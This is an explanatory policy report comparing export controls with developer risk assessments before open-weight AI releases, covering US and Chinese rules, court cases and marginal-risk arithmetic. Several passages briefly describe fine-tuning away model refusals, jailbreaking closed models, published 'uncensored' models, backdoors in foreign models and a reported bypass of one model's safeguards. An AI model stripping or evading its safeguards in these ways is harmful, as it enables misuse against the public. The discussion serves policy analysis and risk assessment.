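# Developer risk assessments before open-weight release as an alternative to export controls

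## Open-weight release and the two policies compared

An open-weight model, or open model, is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone can download the weights, run the model and modify it, and the developer cannot take them back. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users reach the model through an app or a programming interface. Open models let researchers and small firms work with systems they could not afford to train, but criminals and hostile states can use the same systems.

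One proposed answer is export control, under which the government requires a licence before the weights go to certain countries or persons. Another is to require each developer to complete a release assessment, a documented study of the model's risks, before deciding whether and how to publish the weights, and to have an independent body check it. *U.S. Open-Source AI Governance* (Claudia Wilson and Emmie Hine, 2025) compared the two policies and favoured assessments. Wilson worked at the Center for AI Policy, which advised Congress, and Hine at Yale's Digital Ethics Center.

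### What a developer gives away with the weights

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output by doing arithmetic with its weights, which are numbers set during training. The developer runs a very large number of examples through the model and adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training objective. The architecture, training data and training procedure also matter, but anyone who has the weights can use the model without training it.

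Users of a closed model can do little more than send inputs and read outputs. Somebody with the weights can fine-tune the model by training it a little further on new data, such as text in a language that the developer left out. They can also shrink it, by storing the weights at lower precision or deleting some of them, or merge it with another model. Neither shrinking nor merging requires new data. Both take far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch, according to *Background*, a chapter of the 2024 report on open models by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). People with the weights can also run the model on their own computers, so a hospital can use it without sending patient data to the developer.

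Users can alter an open model's safeguards as easily as the rest of the model. If a developer trains it to refuse questions about making a pathogen, for example, a user with the weights can fine-tune the refusals away and share the modified version. Users can also get around a closed model's safeguards by "jailbreaking" it with cleverly worded prompts or, where the developer allows it, by fine-tuning it through the interface. NTIA still judged that open models have significantly fewer safeguards overall. The developer of an open model also cannot see what people do with it or revoke anyone's access.

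It is less certain how much that last difference matters in practice. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer et al., 2024) points out that developers of closed models monitor misuse unevenly and with immature methods. It is therefore hard to tell how often the theoretical safety advantage of a closed model makes it safer in practice. Eighteen experts from AI companies, universities and civil society signed the paper after a Carnegie Endowment meeting.

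The irreversibility of a release is easier to establish. A developer that regrets a release can delete the weights from Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing models, but anyone who has already downloaded them can share them by other means. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls distribution. Takedown requests have some use against very large or heavily used models, which tend to run in commercial data centres with operators who can be held to the law. They achieve very little against a small model on a private machine.

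A restriction is therefore most effective before the weights are released, which is when both export controls and release assessments are meant to act. Besides publishing or withholding the weights, a developer can use staged release, widening access in steps and checking for problems at each step before taking the next. For example, it might first offer an interface, then give access to vetted researchers, and finally publish the weights.

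### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond the baseline, which is what people can already do with existing models and tools. If every hardware shop in town already sells crowbars, one more shop selling them adds almost nothing to the risk of burglary, even though burglars use crowbars.

NTIA turned this into three conditions for its own analysis, all of which a risk must meet. The risk must be greater with open weights than with a comparable closed model. It must also be greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from other technology, such as search engines. Finally, it must be a risk that future releases would add to what existing open models already allow. The conditions are meant to avoid stricter rules for open models than for equally risky alternatives. NTIA added that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another.

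Under this definition, the baseline changes over time, so a model that would have added a great deal of risk in one year may add very little two years later, when several others can do the same things. Assessing each model separately can account for this change more easily than a fixed rule can, provided that somebody can measure how much risk the model adds.

### Six considerations and four policies

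Wilson and Hine wrote shortly after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had released two strong open models, in December 2024 and January 2025. They found policymakers caught between two lines of argument. One started from competition with China and favoured export controls and other regulation. The other started from the values of the open-source movement and opposed restrictions. Most commentators, in their view, took one side and gave the other a passing remark, so they built a rubric that holds both: three ideological considerations and three geopolitical ones. (They write "open-source AI" for what are here open models. Bateman and colleagues keep the terms apart, because many open models carry licences too restrictive to count as open-source software.)

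The ideological considerations are transparency, technological progress and the distribution of power. Wilson and Hine accept each with a reservation. Outsiders can examine an open model, which helps safety, but external audits of a closed model could provide much of the same transparency. Open models have sped up progress mainly in specific applications. In their companion article for Just Security, *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, Wilson and Hine noted that developers had built at least 100,000 models on Meta's Llama family, while advances at the frontier had historically come from closed models and large amounts of computing power. They argue there that DeepSeek, an apparent exception, had drawn on OpenAI's closed model o1. Open release keeps a handful of companies from owning AI, but outside oversight of those companies' decisions might also help distribute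 power.

The geopolitical risks are Chinese misuse of US open models, backdoors in Chinese ones, and the influence that a country gains when the rest of the world builds on its models. A backdoor is a hidden weakness that lets an attacker into the system that runs the model. Wilson and Hine point out that the marginal risk of misuse differs from actor to actor. China may already have powerful closed models. Its developers may also be able to copy capabilities from US closed models by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, as many suspect DeepSeek of doing. One more open US model may then add little to what China can do. A small criminal or terrorist group has no such alternatives, so the same release could add a lot to what it can do.

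These considerations conflict, because a government that keeps US models from Chinese users also makes them harder for everyone else to adopt, and so loses some of the influence it wanted to protect. Wilson and Hine also warn against treating influence as a race to be won by any means, since a country that neglects safety ends up with models it cannot rely on.

They then apply the rubric to four policies:

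1. Broad export controls that keep the components of open models from China.
2. Developer assessments of whether to open each model, with independent audits of those assessments.
3. Audits by companies that provide AI products and services to the government, covering any component that derives from an outside open model.
4. Government funding for a public repository of audits of widely used open models.

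The export controls and the developer assessments are meant to address misuse, while the repository and the audits of government suppliers are meant to address backdoors. Wilson and Hine think the audits would help, though the auditors may lack the information they need and would not normally publish their findings. A repository would make the findings public, if someone can trace where a model's components came from and pay for the work.

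### The verdict on export controls and on assessments

Wilson and Hine judge blanket export controls "sub-optimal and counterproductive". Restricting who may receive the weights would require developers to run a know-your-customer check, which verifies identity and location, on every user of every open model. That would badly disrupt the people who adapt open models to specific uses. The controls would do little to stop China, because a determined buyer can steal the weights or use an intermediary, as has happened with controls on advanced chips. They would also put foreign users off American technology, and they would not address misuse by people inside the United States.

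Such controls would also be new. US export controls on dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) exempt information that is freely available to the public, under what is known as the published exclusion. The Biden administration's Framework for AI Diffusion controlled the weights of closed models only, and a November 2026 rule rescinds it, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports. Senator Josh Hawley went further in early 2025 with a bill to ban the export of all AI models, including open ones, to China and their import from China.

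Under the alternative that Wilson and Hine call more reasonable, the developer investigates what each model can do and how that compares with what is already available. It then chooses a suitable way to release the model and records its reasons. It might release an ordinary model with all its components and no access checks. For a model with chemical or biological capabilities, it might ask academics for an institutional email address before giving them the full components, or restrict the model to vetted researchers. Most open models would stay as easy to get as before, and restrictions on a dangerous model would apply regardless of where the person requesting it lived.

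Wilson and Hine call this policy "industry-led", meaning that the developer assesses the model and decides whether to release it. The label can mislead, because the policy is not self-regulation. The law would require the assessment, and an independent party would check it. Wilson and Hine compare the assessment to Meta's Frontier AI Framework, the company's own procedure for judging its models, but they add oversight by industry bodies or government entities to address the developer's conflict of interest. A trade body that depends on its members would be a very different overseer from an agency with legal powers, so much of the policy's value depends on which of them does the checking.

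A legal duty to assess risks before release would have been a real change from the practice of the time. According to Bateman and colleagues, a small number of for-profit companies had made most of the decisions to release highly capable models, weighing commercial incentives and emerging norms largely in private. As of July 2024, they knew of no compelling evidence that a major company had released an open model that it clearly should not have. They called that judgement tentative because methods for evaluating models were still at an early stage. The value of a legal duty to assess would depend on the quality of those same methods.

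The comparison is also somewhat uneven. Wilson and Hine set blanket export controls against targeted assessments, so some of the advantage they find comes from the targeting. A licence requirement for a few models with dangerous biological capabilities would also leave most users unaffected, and a developer assessment can lead to identity checks, as the example of the institutional email address shows. When both policies are narrow, the difference is that the government decides under export controls, largely by the recipient's country, while the developer decides under assessments, by the model's risk. The argument about domestic misuse still holds, since even a narrow export control does not restrict domestic users. This is probably their strongest argument, but oddly it is not among their six considerations, where the only misuse listed is by China.

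### The third position: monitor now, restrict later if necessary

The US government had taken a different view seven months earlier. In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of powerful models with widely available weights, which NTIA wrote drawing on 332 public comments. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) concluded that the evidence did not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

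*Policy Approaches*, another chapter of the report, lays out NTIA's three broad options. The government could restrict the weights; monitor the field and build the capacity to respond; or accept or actively promote openness. Restriction included export controls and compulsory staged release. NTIA recognized that restriction might keep dangerous tools from some users but would slow research, including safety research, and might drive talent and investment abroad. It acknowledged that targeted restrictions might do less harm than broad ones. Promoting openness would burden developers least but would leave the government poorly informed about risks that might still appear.

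The agency chose monitoring. In *Recommendations*, it asked the government to collect evidence on specific risks, set a threshold for each risk indicator, and consider acting when an indicator crosses its threshold. Monitoring would include the delay between a capability's appearance in closed models and in open ones, which is the time policymakers have to prepare. The government could still restrict access later.

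One difficulty with the plan, which NTIA acknowledged, is that researchers mostly study models that have already been released, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive only after somebody has released a similar one. The agency also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks. As a remedy, it wanted the government to define which models should undergo testing before their weights become widely available, and to publish the results as far as possible. This brings NTIA's position closer to Wilson and Hine's than the word "monitoring" suggests.

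The positions differ over who has to prove what. NTIA held that restrictions on access "should require significant evidence of risk", which leaves developers free to publish unless someone produces that evidence. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report that proposes tiers of release, puts the burden on developers instead, saying they should open a model only when credible evidence shows that they can effectively mitigate its risks. Wilson and Hine take a position between the two, in which a developer need not prove to a regulator that a model is safe but must investigate, give its reasons and let an independent party examine them.

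NTIA also made any restriction conditional on other countries that can build such models restricting them too, because otherwise the risks will persist whatever the United States does. That condition matters more now because many of the leading open models come from China. In September 2025, 63% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face had a Chinese base model, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in mid-2026 US government evaluators judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release.

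## How export controls would apply to open models

US export controls are designed for a known seller sending an identifiable item to a known buyer. A developer that publishes weights has no buyer and usually never learns who downloaded them, which causes difficulty at almost every step of the licensing process.

### The licensing process

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses dual-use exports under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter first checks whether the regulations cover its item. If they do, it classifies the item by looking for a matching entry on a control list, such as 3A090 for certain advanced chips. The entry and the destination country determine whether the exporter needs a licence. The exporter must also check who will receive the item and what it will be used for, because either can trigger the requirement,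 for instance if the buyer is a foreign military-intelligence service. If the exporter needs a licence and no standing exception applies, it must apply to BIS for one.

Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" and can require the same licence as sending it abroad. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally exempted its controls on emerging technology from this requirement because of the likely effect on American businesses.

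A chip exporter can complete all of these steps with some effort. Under a November 2026 rule, BIS expects a company selling advanced chips to a foreign data centre to keep records of the data centre's know-your-customer checks. These checks cover whether anyone from China or another arms-embargoed country owns or controls the data centre's customers. According to National Law Review, a data centre that cannot or will not provide this information raises a red flag, which the exporter must resolve before going ahead.

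When a developer wants to publish a model's weights on Hugging Face, classification is the easiest part of applying export controls. The developer knows what it is publishing, and BIS can write a list entry for weights, as it did in 2025. Modified copies are harder to classify, because people who fine-tune, shrink or merge an open model often publish the result, and each would have to work out whether the new model still fits the entry.

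The destination test does not work for open weights because a public download is available in every country at once. If exporting the weights to China requires a licence, the developer needs one to release them publicly, even if nearly all the downloads come from Canada and France.

To avoid this, the developer would have to check each recipient. A website can estimate a user's location from their internet address, but common software disguises the address, and no address shows nationality, which matters for deemed exports. The developer would therefore have to ask for identity documents. Even then, it would have checked only the first recipients, who could pass the weights on to anybody. It could forbid them to share the weights, but then the model would no longer be open in the ordinary sense.

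BIS would also have trouble reviewing licence applications for open models. An application normally names a recipient and a use, and officials judge whether the recipient is likely to misuse the item or divert it to someone else. An application to publish weights would name neither, so BIS could only decide whether to let the developer release the model to the whole world. To decide sensibly, officials would need to know what the model can do and what it adds to existing models, both of which a release assessment examines. An export control strict enough to cover open models therefore becomes a kind of pre-release review, with BIS making the decision.

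### The published exclusion

Existing law mostly avoids these problems because the exclusion for published material applies at the first step, which decides whether the rules cover an item at all. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the text of the regulation, the EAR do not cover unclassified technology or software "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". SLAC's *Publicly Available*, a guidance page from a US national laboratory, confirms that posting it on a public website is enough. Once the weights are published, the developer does not have to classify them or check who receives them.

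The condition about further dissemination could subject a cautious developer to export controls that a less cautious one escapes by giving the same weights to everybody. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) noted that whether an open model qualifies can depend on the terms of its licence. A developer that gives the weights only to vetted researchers, and forbids them to share, has probably not published the weights in the legal sense, yet Wilson and Hine would have developers handle a dangerous model this way. At present the extra burden is small, because the control list has no entry for weights, and items without an entry generally need an export licence only for embargoed countries, barred recipients and prohibited uses. The burden would grow if BIS introduced a new control on weights and left the exclusion as it is.

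BIS could also narrow the exclusion by amending its regulation. The exclusion already has exceptions for some encryption software and, since 2020, for files posted online that a 3D printer or automated machine tool can directly turn into a gun. The gun files are probably the closest precedent for open weights, since both are digital files that anyone can copy and that the government wants to control because of what people can do with them. The precedent shows that BIS can write such an exception, but an exception for open weights would not make the recipient checks any easier.

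### The January 2025 rule on weights

BIS has controlled weights once, in the Framework for AI Diffusion of January 2025. The rule created a list entry, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computer operations, including any later fine-tuning. It did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or other code. Exporters needed a licence for every destination, though companies from a list of favoured countries could use a standing exception. BIS would presume denial for destinations outside that list. According to Mondaq (2025), BIS did not believe that any existing model met the criteria but expected the most advanced models to do so soon.

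Besides published weights, the rule exempted the weights of any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open one. The reasoning resembles marginal risk, since a control on a closed model achieves little if anyone can download a stronger model. Open releases would thus have gradually loosened the restrictions on closed models. If a developer had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, every closed model trained with fewer would have become exempt.

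However, BIS measured a model's power by the number of operations used to train it, which is a poor indicator of what the model can do. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Yet evaluators at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 comparable overall to a US model released about six months earlier, according to National Law Review. Under the 2025 rule, no Chinese open model trained with that many operations could have exempted a closed model from control, however capable the open model was.

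The rule also applied to weights that foreign companies trained on chips or other equipment covered by the EAR. A Chinese laboratory using such chips could therefore have needed a US licence to export closed weights to a third country, but it would not have needed one if it published the weights.

None of this took effect in practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of the rule, but announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The bureau formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule on computing power which says that the earlier rule "has never been enforced". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that both entry 4E091 and the extension to foreign-trained weights are gone.

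### Bills that would have reached open models

Some members of Congress wanted to go further. In May 2024 a bipartisan group in the House introduced the ENFORCE Act, which would have given the Commerce Department express authority to control exports of AI systems that endanger national security and to require Americans to get a licence before helping foreigners with such systems. According to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, officials in 2024 seemed to be heading towards limits based on computing power, and it was unclear how anyone could restrict the movement of open-source software.

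The bill defined the systems it covered largely by their capabilities, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The definition did not depend on whether the weights were public, so BIS could have applied the new power to open models. The bill would have settled whether BIS had the authority, but left BIS to work out how to license a download. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, but it never became law.

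Senator Hawley's bill of January 2025, which has not become law, would ban both AI exports to China and AI imports from it. It sets no threshold for size or danger and carries the criminal penalties of existing export law, which run to 20 years in prison. Almost any American developer who published weights would risk a violation, since people in China can reach most public websites directly or through an intermediary. The import ban could apply to an American who downloaded a model from DeepSeek. Under such a ban, BIS would not have to judge individual models and recipients, but a harmless translation model would be treated the same as one that can help make a weapon.

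### Whether a licence to publish weights restricts free speech

A law that makes developers ask permission before publishing also raises a constitutional question. American courts considered a similar question in the 1990s, when the government required licences for putting encryption software online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of his encryption method. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeal judges in California ruled for him by two to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, so the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, meaning a requirement of official permission before speaking. The majority also found that the scheme gave officials too much discretion and lacked firm deadlines and adequate court review.

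The ruling has less legal force than its reputation suggests, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case. The government then relaxed the encryption rules, so the rehearing never produced a decision. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a stronger precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs for a course he taught. Another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that what the code does when it runs is relevant to the government's interest in regulating it.

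Opponents of controls on open models can argue that weights deserve the same protection. Researchers publish weights so that colleagues can examine and build on their work, much as Bernstein wanted to publish his code.

The government's best reply is that weights differ from source code, which programmers write and other programmers can read. Weights come from a training process, and although researchers can learn a lot by studying them, hardly anyone reads them to find out what the developer thinks. The government would say that it is regulating what the model does when someone runs it. It could cite *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. Under that approach, the government must still show an important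 interest and must not restrict much more speech than it needs to. A control on a few models with dangerous biological capabilities would have a fair chance of meeting that test, much better than a ban on exporting all AI models would have.

Even a court that accepted this reply might object to how the scheme worked, as the *Bernstein* majority did. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing regime for them should include First Amendment protections. Under the reasoning in *Bernstein*, those protections would be published criteria, deadlines and prompt access to a court. Developers may need the constitutional argument because non-constitutional ones tend to fail. Cremean (2026), in a law review article on the main export control statute, argues that courts will uphold the agency's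 export decisions but acknowledges that open-source software complicates matters.

### The June 2026 letters to Anthropic

The Commerce Department's most dramatic use of export controls on AI models so far applied to two closed models and did not rely on a list entry. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A few days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed letter", which BIS uses to tell a company that it needs a licence for transactions that its general rules may not cover. The letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could have access to the models, including foreigners inside the United States such as Anthropic's own foreign employees.

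The letter apparently followed a warning from another American company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. A user who bypassed them could use the models to find unknown software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. According to ChinaTalk's podcast, the warning came from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

The law firm Mayer Brown analysed the letter for Mondaq (2026) and discussed two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The EAR also let BIS require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence service in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis, but found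 no precedent for using a country-specific provision to require a licence for every foreigner.

It is also doubtful that using a closed model through an interface counts as an export. Under *§ 734.15 Release*, a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, technology reaches a foreign person when that person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology or source code, or receives it in an oral or written exchange. Fable 5 users sent questions and received answers while the weights stayed on servers Anthropic controlled. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Members of Congress had proposed a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that they thought BIS lacked it. Mayer Brown mentions a narrower reading of the directive, in which BIS was concerned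 with the dangerous outputs and was not claiming control over AI models in general. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone. The letter also covered foreigners in the United States, so blocking foreign countries would not have been enough, and the company could not verify each user's nationality in real time. On 26 June, a second letter lifted the requirement on Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, but Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions later that month. According to National Law Review, the government never published anything about the episode in the Federal Register,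 where new rules normally appear.

The episode suggests that such an order would be harder to apply to open models. Anthropic had its own accounts and servers and still could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice. The developer of an open model would have far less information about its users. The order also took effect within hours only because Anthropic could switch the models off. If Anthropic had published the weights that Tuesday, a letter on Friday would not have affected the copies people had already downloaded.

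The exclusion for published items does not cover unpublished weights, so BIS could try to stop a planned release by sending the developer a letter before publication, without a public rule or public reasons. It is untested whether BIS may lawfully forbid a publication that would itself take the weights outside the EAR. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS knows which technical features concern it, it could instead publish a control under a temporary category for items that have no permanent entry, so that all developers would know the limits.

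Informal pressure may also be enough. On the day of the second letter, another developer said that, at the government's request, it was limiting its newest model to a small group of partners, which is a form of staged release.

### China's draft controls

China may soon control the export of weights more directly than the United States ever has. In July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce was reportedly talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) about limits on transferring weights and training data abroad, as discussed in Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions to China's catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. According to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*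 (2026), 23 of them concern AI.

For large models, the draft would require a licence to export the weights, source code, architecture design and certain training methods. A model falls under it by meeting any one of three tests:

- **Training:** at least 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the abandoned US rule.
- **Size:** at least two trillion parameters, a parameter being one of the numbers that make up the weights.
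- **Rank:** a place in the world's top ten in public evaluations, whether for overall performance, a specialised ability, volume of use, safety or training efficiency.

As of 20 October, ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model that met the training test, but four that met the size test, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The size test is better suited to catching the models Chinese developers build. These developers are short of computing power, so they often build very large models that use only a small part of their network for any one task, which keeps the number of training operations low. However, a developer could avoid the size test by keeping a model just under two trillion parameters. The rank test is the vaguest, because the draft names no ranking body and a high place on any single measure might be enough to meet it.

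Under the draft, foreigners could go on using Chinese models through interfaces, websites and apps without a licence. The US Commerce Department took roughly the opposite position in June, when it treated access to a closed model as an export. The draft also exempts weights that are already public, so developers have a reason to publish their next large models before the rules become final.

The effect on new open models is less clear. A ministry spokesperson promised that open-source technology would be cleared immediately once the developer files. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said that it was uncertain what this would mean in practice, and that the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and foreign cloud companies. If clearance is automatic, the government would learn of each release in advance without having to judge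 millions of unknown recipients, and the system would be closer to a register of releases than to an export control. But the government could later start refusing some filings. In an opinion column, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Catherine Thorbecke similarly argues that Beijing is not cutting off the supply of open models now but is making clear that it can.

One part of the plan took effect immediately. Since 16 October, Chinese exporters have had to register any export of the 40 technologies in advance, and also register exports already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such an interim system in earlier revisions of the catalogue. A company must register if it sells or licenses the technology abroad or comes under foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can add triggers. The existing triggers do not clearly cover putting weights on a public website, but the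 registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases.

The public consultation closed on 15 November 2026, but there appears to be no final version of the revised catalogue yet. The licence requirement will come into force only when that catalogue takes effect. Until then, the registration duty continues.

### Where controls can still work

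In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, the lawyer Joe Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. He argues that export controls can still work, but only at chokepoints where somebody identifiable can still grant or refuse access to something that others need.

One view is that licensing downloads is difficult largely because nobody can control who has access to a model after its release, whereas the developer can before it. A company that hosts a model on its own servers keeps that control for as long as it does so, as Anthropic did in June, but the legal basis for treating hosted access as an export is weak.

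Export controls can also target computing power, where the US government has concentrated its efforts. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The limit is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. BIS says the rule is needed to keep such companies from training or running advanced models. Regulators can apply this kind of control without knowing who has downloaded which weights. A Chinese company with a copy of a very large American open model may still struggle to offer it to millions of users if it lacks enough chips.

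The legal basis is uncertain here too. BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, since the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers, and that the bill has not become law.

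Chip controls also become less effective as models get smaller. If a capable model runs on a private computer, someone who wants help with a single attack does not need a data centre. Once they have the weights, no exporter has to apply for a licence, so the developer's decision to publish such models is the one that matters.

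## How a developer assesses a model before release

A release assessment is a forecast. The developer tries to estimate how much more harm people could do with the weights than without them, before anyone outside the company has them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea of marginal risk into a procedure for doing this. They adapted it from threat modelling, in which computer-security specialists work out who might attack a system, and how, before deciding how to protect it. The procedure has six steps:

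1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Gather evidence of the marginal risk.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the new risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to score seven studies of how people might misuse open models, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons. Six were incomplete. None of the six was enough on its own to show that open models had increased the risk to society, though the gaps did not make their findings wrong. The scoring also helped explain why researchers disagreed so sharply, since they had covered different steps and made different assumptions.

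Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure covers only known kinds of misuse and leaves out both a model's benefits and what society loses if the developer withholds it. A developer that has completed all six steps therefore still has to decide whether to release the model.

### The threat and the actor

The developer needs to describe a particular misuse, how it would be carried out, and who would do it. "Cyberattacks" is too broad a threat to assess, because it covers activities that need different defences, such as finding a weakness in someone's software and writing malware. Kapoor and colleagues complain that researchers often lump these together. The attacker's identity matters because, as Wilson and Hine pointed out, a release that adds little to China's capabilities may add a lot to those of a small criminal group.

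In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) argues that developers' risk assessments routinely leave the assumed attacker unstated, describe the attacker inconsistently or give no evidence for the assumption. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organizational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has several levels, which Zhang takes from research on terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity.

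An attacker who has never worked in a laboratory and has a few thousand dollars and a month to spare might get a good deal of help from a model that explains basic techniques. A team with a trained microbiologist, a working laboratory and a year might get none from that model, but a good deal from one that can work out why an experiment failed. The novice would never get far enough to need that kind of help. If the developer reports only that its model "could assist with biological weapons", readers can't tell which kind of attacker it could help.

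Zhang wants developers to choose an attacker profile before they run any tests, much as medical researchers publish their analysis plan before a trial. Otherwise, a developer that gets a worrying result can decide that only an unrealistically skilled attacker could have obtained it. Developers that use the same profiles could also compare their results. The proposal is new, and its value will depend on whether developers choose profiles that match the people they have reason to worry about.

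With open models, the person who modifies the model and the person who misuses it may be different people. Someone with skill and money can remove the safeguards once and publish the result, and a novice can then download it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. If a developer is worried about novices, the attacker profile should therefore combine a novice's knowledge of biology with an expert's ability to alter the model.

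### The baseline and what the model adds

The baseline consists of the existing risk and the existing defences. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate its importance with an example from biology. Open language models can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but much of the same information is on the internet. Researchers who agree on everything a model can do can still reach opposite conclusions if only some of them compare it with the baseline.

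The calculation itself is simple. If the number of attempts stays the same, then

added successes = number of attempts × (success rate with the new model − success rate at the baseline)

In this invented example, people make 200 attempts a year at some kind of attack. With the best existing open model, 2.0% of the attempts succeed, or 4 a year. With the new model, 2.6% would succeed, or 5.2 a year, so the release would add 1.2 successful attacks a year.

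Now suppose that without any AI only 1.0% of the attempts would succeed, or 2 a year. Against that baseline, the figure for the same model is 3.2 rather than 1.2. The 1.2 is the effect of this release if people can still use the existing model, while the 3.2 also includes the harm that the existing model makes possible. A developer deciding whether to publish needs the 1.2. A government deciding how much to spend on defences would probably care more about the 3.2.

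A risk figure is therefore of little use unless the developer names the baseline. The developer in the example could truthfully report that its model adds 0.6 percentage points to the success rate, makes success 30% more likely, or makes success 160% more likely than it would be without AI. Readers would probably find the last figure much more worrying than the first.

The formula also assumes that the release does not change how many people try or how much damage each successful attack does. If the new model were easier to run and drew in another 50 attempts a year, there would be 250 attempts and 6.5 successes, and the release would add 2.5 successes instead of 1.2. A model could also make each success more damaging without changing the number of successes. Tests of what a model can do will not reveal either change.

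Kapoor and colleagues note that the baseline can also be a hypothetical release, such as offering the same model through an interface. If users can easily get around the interface's safeguards, publishing the weights adds less risk than it seems to.

Measuring the baseline is harder than choosing it. Zhang notes that comparisons of marginal risk need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish. Developers have to test existing models themselves because the success rate with the best one is not published, and the result depends on how hard they try. A developer that spends weeks improving its own model's test performance but runs its rivals' models as downloaded will exaggerate what its own model adds. A developer that wants permission to release has an incentive to do the opposite and make existing models look as dangerous as possible. In the example, raising the baseline from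 2.0% to 2.4% would cut the added successes from 1.2 to 0.4 without any change to the new model.

### How the baseline drifts

Marginal risk has a more serious weakness when developers release one model after another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer may publish any model that adds no more than 1.5 successes a year to what the best existing open model allows. Five successive releases each raise the success rate by 0.6 percentage points.

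| Release | Best existing open model | New model | Added successes against the best existing model | Added successes against a baseline fixed at 2.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2.6% | 3.2% | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 3.2% | 3.8% | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 3.8% | 4.4% | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 4.4% | 5.0% | 1.2 | 6.0 |

Each of the five releases passes because it adds 1.2 successes a year and the limit is 1.5. Each then becomes part of the baseline for the next. Together they raise the total from 4 successes a year to 10. If five different companies made the releases, each could say with some justification that its own had made little difference.

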